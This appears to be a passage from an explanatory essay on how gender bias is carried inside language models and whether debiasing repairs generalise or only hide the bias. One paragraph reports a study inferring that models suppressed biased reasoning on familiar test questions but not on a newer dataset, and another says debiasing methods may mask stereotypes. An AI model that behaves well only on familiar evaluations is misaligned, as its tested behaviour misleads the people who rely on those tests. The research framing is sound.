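The reply is convincing as long as the model and its prompts stay close to those in the tests. For new prompts, the mechanism affects whether a repair will still work. Suppose a developer removes the bias for 100 professions. If the model uses a shared gender value, as in A, and the repair changes how later layers read it, the bias should also shrink for professions that weren't in the training data. If the model looks up each profession separately, as in C, the repair may leave every other profession as biased as before. Testing more professions would reveal this, but no benchmark can include every way a prompt might suggest a stereotype.

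Pearman and colleagues may have found a repair that didn't extend to new prompts. The models' written reasoning contained explicitly biased statements only for SocioEconomicQA, the one dataset released after the models' training data ended. The researchers infer that the models had learned to suppress bias on familiar questions. That may be right, but the models' answers don't show the same pattern, since only one of the five models, Llama-8B, chose "unknown" least often on that dataset.

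Later fine-tuning could also bring the bias back if a repair works by adding a signal that cancels the original gender value, because fine-tuning could weaken that signal. Less of the bias could return if the early layers no longer write the value. For repairs that corrupt a fixed list of edges, Chandna and colleagues' fine-tuning results for nationality bias suggest that the list may stop matching the edges that carry the bias.

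The mechanism matters most when someone claims to have removed a bias, because a model can also score low when the bias is merely hidden. Yang and colleagues examined versions of BERT debiased with four earlier methods. These models had fewer biased heads than the originals, but some remained. In three of the four, heads that had counteracted the bias now increased it. Yang and colleagues suggest that the methods may partly cover up stereotypes, though they base this on head scores and didn't test whether the bias could return.

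To support a claim that debiasing removed a stereotype, researchers would have to run a new search on the debiased model. They could look for a swap between "nurse" and "engineer" that still changes the pronoun, or for a component whose ablation restores the original preference. If they tested only the components they edited, they would miss a stereotype that still affects the pronoun through other components.
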